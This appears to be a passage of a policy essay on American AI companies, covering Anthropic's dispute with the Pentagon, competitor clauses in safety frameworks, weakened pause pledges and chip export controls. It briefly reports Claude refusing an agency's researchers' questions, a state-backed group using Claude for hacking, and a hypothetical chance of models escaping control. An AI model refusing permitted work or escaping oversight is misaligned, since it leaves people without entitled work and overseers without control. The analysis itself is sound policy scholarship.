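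Amodei would completely forbid using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against a country's own population. He doesn't think existing American law is enough. The government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution. Until recently, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was loyal. He would support new civil-liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, and he thinks the worst uses of powerful AI should count as crimes against humanity.

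He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists under strict controls, because democracies may need them for defence. He mainly fears that too few people would have "fingers on the button", so that a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such systems directly.

These are mostly limits on what a government does at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed out that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate against foreign autocracies. It added that Anthropic supplies Claude to the government through the software company Palantir, whose products help American immigration officers track down migrants. The article said that this did not cross Amodei's red lines, but that his products could still strengthen autocracy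 at home.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A month after Amodei published his essay, the American government challenged the limits he had set. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of Claude, the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz called a similar phrase in the department's public demand highly unusual language for a contract.

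Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to the weapons mostly because he considered current models too unreliable. He offered to help improve them, and he supported the military's use of Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

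The department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. It had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

On 27 February, Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei used the argument for a democratic lead to defend his refusal of the government's demand, saying that "we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia".

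OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk, and asked that every lab be offered the same terms.

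| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI's contract allows |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, with stated limits |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, even with bought data |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | No independent control where law or department policy requires a human |
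| Technical safeguards | Limits built into Claude | Cloud use only, OpenAI's own filters, OpenAI staff with security clearance |

The surveillance clause originally prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which might have allowed the use of purchased records that Amodei had warned about. OpenAI and the department added stronger wording on 2 March. The new wording is close to what Anthropic had asked for, although the meaning of "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still be disputed.

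The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's red line because it applies only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud and nobody can install them on a drone. But a model in a data centre could direct a swarm of drones by radio while simpler software flew each one. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and staff to detect such use.

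Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. In February, more than 100 Google workers had asked their company for limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", as Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* reported. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Office of Senator Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its contracts. Outsiders can't check whether the other companies got better or worse terms than OpenAI.

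### Two courts and a pending appeal

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts disagreed about the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first. She found that the department wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explained that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers risks from "any person". The department therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, and that its public statements about AI safety had played no part.

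Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a possible operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

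The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that it was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank close to Trump urged the judges to refuse, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models. Former CIA director Leon Panetta sided with Anthropic. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

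As of 20 November, the request was still pending. The Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocked the broader designation. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a CNBC interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and argued that a supplier whose terms forbid weapons work is a risk to all of those developers.

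Michael has a point. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that decides what the army may do has taken over some of the government's power. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and claims only the right to decline two kinds of work. The Pentagon could have respected that and just bought from someone else, but it also tried to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

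The dispute therefore weakens the case for trusting the American government with powerful AI, since the government punished a company that wanted limits on domestic surveillance. But Anthropic could sue the defence secretary, win in one court and sell shares to the public while the other case went on. A Chinese lab in a similar dispute with the Chinese military could hardly count on that. The best argument for a democratic lead is that courts, legislatures and newspapers can correct a government's mistakes. Here, though, the first final ruling took almost six months, which is slow for a technology that changes this quickly.

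### Power in a few companies

Even if governments behave well, a democratic lead could leave enormous power with the few companies that build the AI. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory written after a discussion with Altman, argued that America has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. It said developers should distribute AI's power from the start, and compared the alternative to violent revolutions, which often promise freedom but produce authoritarian regimes.

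Amodei lists AI companies among the actors he fears, though he ranks them below governments. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. Such promises would help, but the companies could drop them, as Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Zuckerberg would spread the power by publishing models, but this also gives them to dictators. Defenders of the companies can reply that a legislature can regulate or break up a firm, while nobody can do that to the Chinese Communist Party. That reply is weaker if competition with China makes legislators afraid to slow the firms down.

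### Countries in neither camp

Most countries build no frontier models and haven't joined either side. About 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a joint declaration on AI at the Paris summit where Anthropic called for democracies to lead. The United States and Britain refused. A government in Brazil or Kenya may worry about depending on American companies as well as Chinese ones, and it has no say in American or Chinese elections. China has appealed to such governments directly. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI.

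In his 2024 article, Altman did promise poorer countries a role in setting norms, and he suggested a fund to help countries that accepted democratic rules build their own computing capacity. Supporters can also argue that a small country is safer relying on a power with independent courts. But the companies don't apply the division between democracies and autocracies strictly. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a programme for countries that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails", and its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy that bans political parties. The partnership may keep the Emirates from turning to China. It also puts large data centres in a country without a democratic government, and Amodei warns in his essay that an undemocratic government could seize such data centres and use the AI in them for its own ends.

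## The argument that restraint fails if rivals go on

American executives who warn about AI often justify continuing to build it by arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful companies would carry on and end up with the most powerful models. The danger would be just as great, they say, and worse people would control the technology. In 2018, OpenAI feared the same kind of race but drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

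### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

With one fewer competitor, the leader would have more time for precautions. In the Armstrong model of a race, a team with no enmity towards the leader has no reason to cut corners to overtake it, and OpenAI was promising to be such a team.

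But OpenAI kept broad discretion to judge whether another project was careful enough and to settle the details case by case. If OpenAI and a rival each considered the other reckless, OpenAI would never have to stop competing. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, which is a reason to keep competing for as long as the race lasts.

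OpenAI's Charter included a promise to give up its own attempt so that somebody else could finish. In February 2023, OpenAI still cited this promise as one way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Altman did not repeat it in his April 2026 principles. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The labs would presumably wait together during those periods, rather than one giving up its attempt for another.

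### American rivals and Chinese rivals

Anthropic made the case against stopping alone in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. It described a collective action problem, in which no company can get the result everyone wants by acting alone. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused and others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

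The less careful developers could be American or Chinese, and it matters a lot which. An American lab that stopped alone could easily lose its place to another American lab, but one law could make all of them stop, so the argument about American rivals is mainly a reason to pass such a law. No American law can stop a Chinese developer like DeepSeek, but the American labs could use part of their lead over China to pause together.

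Companies do not always distinguish between the two versions of this argument. In November 2026, Amodei rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is a reason for the American labs not to stop together for long, but it isn't much of a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, because OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China.

In the same passage, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would leave frontier AI to careless developers, according to the reasoning in Anthropic's policy, but he evidently thinks some dangers would justify it.

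Companies can also hold back alone for a while. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of OpenAI's 30 November essay, the company said that pausing had hurt it competitively and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI evidently considered the disadvantage bearable. But a short pause after a serious incident is weak evidence about whether a company could withstand stopping for a year.

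### The clauses about competitors

Several companies have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. At least six compared their own risks with those of competitors' models, or allowed for such a comparison.

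OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025, which applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share evidence that they were. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause may change in the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

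Anthropic broadened its exception over time. In 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it said it might do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then argue to the American government for regulation.

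Until 2026, these were exceptions to a promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
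- Every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic does not yet match them.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals reach this level in the same month, and one rival is careless. A race is most dangerous in this situation, but Anthropic has not promised to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use this freedom quietly. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must publish a report on how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the report.

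Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another justification for changing the policy, unrelated to careless rivals. The old policy required Anthropic to take very expensive precautions or even pause once a model passed a high threshold, which gave it an incentive not to admit that one had. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had passed the threshold for automated research, and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like. Evidence that unclear makes an incentive to deny passing the threshold especially harmful.

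In April 2026, Anthropic made changes that it described as mostly clarifications, including that it could still pause in other circumstances. In the July version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise.

For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the table shows the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025.

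| Company | Date of version | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | May lower safeguards on five conditions |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Exception to a general promise |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Promises to delay in two situations |
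| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Removed in September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" | Calls some precautions effective only if rivals take them too |
| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | A model is critical only if no other would do |
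| Microsoft | February 2025 | "marginal capability uplift" | Compares the model with existing tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Might include comparison with other models |

Google DeepMind may also relax the security around a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Amazon's wording is the weakest evidence of a competitor clause because its example of an existing tool is internet search.

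OpenAI would have to tell the public if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. Meta and Microsoft consider rivals earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. If the comparison with rivals keeps a model below the critical level, they have no safeguard to lower and no change to announce, so outsiders would find the rivals' influence much harder to notice.

### When a weaker safeguard adds little risk

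Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, because it is easier to estimate than total risk and because a company learns little by testing whether its model can explain something already in textbooks. But they object to using a careless competitor as the baseline. They write that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. They note one rough precedent in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

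A company that relies on a rival's carelessness first has to know how dangerous the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, and it may know neither. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, but it applied them anyway. Anthropic knows far less about OpenAI's models than about its own. A rival may also exaggerate its model's abilities in a press release or not disclose some of its safeguards.

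Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards may add more risk than they seem to. A man who wants to make a biological weapon might use a well-known American chatbot every day without knowing that a less famous open model would help him, and he would need to rent servers to run that model. If the American company relaxes its safeguards because the open model exists, he gets help he would not otherwise have found. He might also get further with both models than with either alone, if each is better at different steps.

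The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives one user in a million advice that leads to a death, a company with 200 million users can expect 200 deaths, however many deaths its competitors cause. The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent. Escaped models might also help each other. So the argument is strongest for misuse of an ability that is already widely available, and weakest for the danger OpenAI stressed in November 2026.

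Chinese competition also gives American companies little reason to relax safeguards on new models. A Chinese open model that is six months behind may make the safeguards on a six-month-old American model less useful, but it does not give criminals the abilities of the newest American model.

Williams and colleagues point to a commercial motive that none of the frameworks states, which is that safeguards take time and money. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power. A rival that skips it can use that computing power to serve customers or train its next model.

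### How small steps add up

Suppose the AI models already on sale carry 10 units of catastrophic risk in total, and companies A, B and C each consider an increase of up to 10 per cent small. A relaxes a safeguard and adds one unit. B does the same, judging its increase against the new total, and then C does too.

| Company | Total before | Total after | Increase the company sees | Increase since the start |
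|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 11 | 12 | 9% | 20% |
| C | 12 | 13 | 8% | 30% |

Each company can truthfully report that it added little, yet the total has risen by almost a third. A and C each added one unit, but C's step looks smaller because A and B had already raised the total. After ten such steps the total would have doubled, and the tenth would look like an increase of only 5 per cent. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and think it is plausible, especially if no regulator is watching the total.

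If all three companies used the original 10 units as a fixed baseline, C would see that it was taking the total to 30 per cent above that baseline. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what rivals' models already allow. But it does not promise to stop at any particular level of total risk.

Standards can also fall suddenly if one careless company gives all the others a reason to relax at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer would limit the fall. But even if every other company made and kept that promise, they could all drop to just above the careless company's level.

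### The weakened promises to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models approached agreed danger lines. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Even so, one expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also criticized OpenAI's competitor clause.

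Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panellists share its concerns. Anthropic's own documents still support the finding about the company. Google's record is more mixed. The reviewers thought Google had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, but it also removed the line that made its precautions depend on those of others. Meta had added provisions on loss of control, which its 2025 framework lacked.

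The companies also became more willing to talk about pausing. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Hassabis had said he would support a pause. But all of them wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none committed to going first. A company could take this position because it believes stopping alone is useless, or because it does not want to stop and knows that such an agreement is unlikely.

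### The race to the top

But Amodei has also long said that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its good practices because they do not want to lose staff, customers or public approval. If he is right, one company's restraint can spread, so giving up some profit need not be futile.

His main evidence comes from hiring. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few candidates have done this, he wrote, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He believes customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

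This is plausible, but it is one executive's account of his own company's influence. He did not name the practices or count how often rivals adopted them. Williams and colleagues give independent reasons to expect the effect. A company known for safety may attract staff and customers more easily and may be ready sooner for future regulation.

The spread of safety frameworks also fits Amodei's account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and two years later 13 organisations had one. But governments had also asked for these frameworks, and 16 developers promised them at Seoul. Exceptions to the frameworks spread as well. Anthropic widened its clause about competitors in October 2024, and by April 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published comparable wording. The order of events does not prove that anyone copied Anthropic, but excuses could spread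 between companies in the same way as good practices.

Amodei says the strategy works better for the company in the lead, which can pull others along more forcefully, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

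Mowshowitz responded on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that this pushes its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad bargain if safety practices at the "top" are still "woefully inadequate", as he thinks they are. Amodei had admitted that a company can still influence others when it isn't the leader, only less powerfully. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could therefore give up some speed and keep some of its influence.

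He liked the hiring story but doubted what it proves. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit in there, and may name a safety practice for that reason. The rejected company then overestimates how much candidates care about that practice.

Embedded evaluators are a better test of Amodei's theory, because outsiders can see who promised what. Anthropic committed to them first and OpenAI followed, as the theory predicts. But both then delivered less than they had promised. Mowshowitz reported that they were not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

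He does not accept China as a sufficient reason to rule out a pause either. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially because he doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. If Amodei says yes, rivals are the obstacle, and a coordinated slowdown could remove it. If Amodei says no, he would keep building even if every rival were willing to stop, so his case has to rest on AI's benefits and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely.

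## Chips, distillation and open weights

Most of the American companies say the United States has to stay ahead of China until their rivals agree to stop, but they want very different laws for doing so. Their positions are easiest to compare in early 2025, when the White House asked everyone the same question.

On 6 February 2025, the White House's science office asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. *Comments Received in Response to*, NITRD's official page for the answers, says the plan would set out how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that month that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. A company that wanted something from this administration therefore had much more reason to mention China than extinction.

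### Five answers to the White House

On chips, most of the companies were reacting to the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to stop China from getting American chips through other countries. The rule put fewer than 20 close allies in a top tier that could buy unlimited AI chips. Most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, were in a second tier with caps, and China was in a third tier that could not buy advanced chips.

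The table relies on Platformer for Meta's answer. Microsoft had not published its answer when *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the companies. Microsoft's row therefore comes from reports of a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, about the diffusion rule. A dash means that these accounts don't mention the subject.

| Company | Chips | Government testing | Copyright | State laws | Severe risk | China |
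|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strict controls on China, no caps for friendly countries | Voluntary, with legal protection in return | Training on protected works is fair use | Preempt those on frontier-model security | A few lines on hacking and CBRN weapons | Throughout |
| Anthropic | Control more chips, allow fewer orders without a licence | Keep the AI Safety Institute, require tests if the evidence supports it | Not mentioned | No request for preemption | A section on biological weapons and hacking | Mostly under chips and testing |
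| Google | "Balanced" controls, less burden on cloud companies | Voluntary, by a company's home government | Fair use and similar exceptions | Preempt those on frontier models | A few passages on CBRN weapons and hacking | One passage, on patents |
| Meta | No export controls on open models | – | Fair use, by executive order | – | No use of the word "safety" | Main argument for open models |
| Microsoft | More countries without caps, better enforcement | – | – | – | – | A reason to check who rents chips abroad |

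OpenAI (2025) cited China in support of almost every request it made. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that each new law helps China, because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The argument is somewhat persuasive for open models, since a state can't easily fine a developer in Hangzhou for a file that people have already downloaded. But the same objection applies to almost any American law on AI, including the licences Altman supported in his 2023 Senate testimony.

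OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unlimited data and American ones lose fair use. Platformer found it absurd that America would lose at once because its companies had to pay for data. Paying for a newspaper archive doesn't stop a company from training on it. OpenAI's argument is stronger where owners refuse to sell or are too numerous to find. Even then, the loss would have to be very large to decide the race, because much recent progress comes from specialised training after a model's initial training on internet text.

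Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Google still wanted the government to be able to run voluntary tests of models for CBRN and hacking risks. It proposed that a company's home government test its models and that other countries accept the results, so France, for example, would not retest Gemini before Google could sell it there. Google also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

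Anthropic (2025) discussed severe risk at the greatest length. It disclosed that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons even when the malicious purpose was obvious. But Anthropic framed these risks as national security issues. It came closest to discussing loss of control when it proposed a government study of the security needed to keep "sufficient control" over AI systems that act on their own.

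Platformer, whose writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, reported that OpenAI and Google had each used the word "safety" only once. The word appears at least three times in OpenAI's answer, though always in the name of an institute or in passages about standards and regulators. Platformer was right about the general tone, since little in these answers suggests that the leaders of three of the five companies had ranked AI with nuclear war.

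### The case for keeping chips from China

Amodei set out his reasons for export controls in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Many people had concluded from DeepSeek's R1 model that good models no longer needed many chips. He replied that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on more capable models, so demand for chips keeps growing. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027.

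This is why he thought export controls could work even if some chips reached China. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, some bought before a ban, some still legal to sell and some perhaps smuggled. He argued that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to hide millions. If China got millions, he argued, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If it didn't, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might extend their lead by using AI to build better AI.

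Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, took the argument to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important factor America could control. He argued that China lags seriously only in making chips and is strong in everything else AI needs. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it trains far more scientists and engineers.

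Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies' chips are made in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Together, that would give American designs about 400 times the computing power of Chinese ones. Yet 80,000 Hours puts America's total advantage over China at only about 16 times. The estimates are rough and measure different things, but the difference suggests that China gets most of its computing power from American designs, whether it buys, smuggles or rents the chips. That would explain why Anthropic spends so much effort on loopholes.

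The diffusion rule itself had a loophole. Companies in second-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and these orders didn't count towards a country's cap. A smuggler with 30 front companies could have ordered 51,000 chips this way, about as many as DeepSeek reportedly had. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, and wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

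Chhabra argued that chip-making tools matter even more than stolen chips in the long run, because a full set of tools can produce chips for years. China cannot legally buy the most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But it can still get other foreign tools, parts and repairs, and Chhabra wanted America's allies to cut these off too.

His most vivid evidence was a hacking campaign that Anthropic caught in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. This is good evidence that AI helps hackers but much weaker evidence for chip controls, because the attackers used an American model on American servers. Controls on who can use Claude would have been more relevant.

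Anthropic had tightened those controls that month. It already refused customers in China, and it now also refused companies based elsewhere if Chinese entities owned more than half of them. Chhabra told the senators that he knew of no other frontier lab that had gone so far, and he asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to every American lab's models. Such a restriction would serve Anthropic's stated security aim, since a Chinese firm that loses Claude can otherwise switch to another American model. It would also stop rivals from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away.

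### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks the controls have backfired. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He argued that the controls had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers, money and a reason to develop chips faster. He wanted Chinese developers, who he says make up about half of the world's AI researchers, to keep building on American technology. He has also said that China's army would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

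A fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market can support either side. Suppose China used to buy a million AI chips a year, 950,000 of them from Nvidia, and now buys 500,000, half of them from Nvidia. Nvidia's share has fallen from 95 to 50 per cent and, as Huang warned, Chinese chipmakers are selling more chips, in this case five times as many. But China also gets half as many new chips, which is what Amodei wanted.

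Chhabra replied to Huang that China intends to replace American suppliers whatever Washington does. He argued that Beijing will buy American chips only until China can make its own, and that those chips will meanwhile help Chinese AI companies win customers abroad. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips fits both accounts, because the export controls might have forced it or it might have happened anyway.

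Amodei and Huang also seem to be thinking about different periods, so they could disagree about policy even if both are right about chips. If the decisive years for AI are 2026 to 2028, as Amodei believes, a few million extra chips now matter a great deal, and a stronger Huawei in 2035 matters much less. If AI develops over decades, Huang's worry about losing the Chinese market for good is more serious.

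OpenAI, Google and Microsoft took positions between these two. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about China, and even suggested extending the controls to more chips and to data centre components. But it wanted to treat the rest of the world as a market to win. Under its proposal, any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" could join the top tier, and only countries with a record of letting chips leak would stay in the second. It also wanted the US government to coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips.

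Microsoft made a similar commercial argument. According to WorldECR's *Microsoft warns AI export controls threaten US leadership* (2025), Smith objected that the diffusion rule capped exports to fast-growing markets and undermined President Trump's aim of reducing the trade deficit. But he wanted more money to enforce the rule's requirement that advanced chips go only into certified data centres. Meyer explained that this would make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips from small providers in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions. Google supported the aim of protecting national security but thought the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Of the four, only Anthropic asked for tighter limits on second-tier countries.

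### What Washington did

The Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025, but its policy on direct sales to China has changed several times. At first, the main dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with existing limits. It is weaker than the H100 for training a model from scratch, but very good at generating text. Anthropic wanted it controlled because newer training methods have a model generate huge numbers of attempted answers and learn from the best ones. In April 2025, the administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence. It reversed this in July, after Huang lobbied for the chip, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

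The Action Plan also came out in July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but called strict export controls a crucial next step.

The next dispute was over the much more powerful H200. Chhabra told the Senate that relaxing chip controls could come to look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department issued rules for the sales in January 2026. That month, Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

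Beijing then held up purchases by its own companies, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers. This supports Chhabra's claim that China does not want to depend on American chips, and it weakens the case for Huang's plan, which needs China to accept that dependence. It also slightly weakens Anthropic's case, because a government that thought a few hundred thousand H200s would decide the race would presumably have bought them as fast as it could.

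Anthropic now backs three bills that would make the controls harder for a president to loosen or a smuggler to evade:

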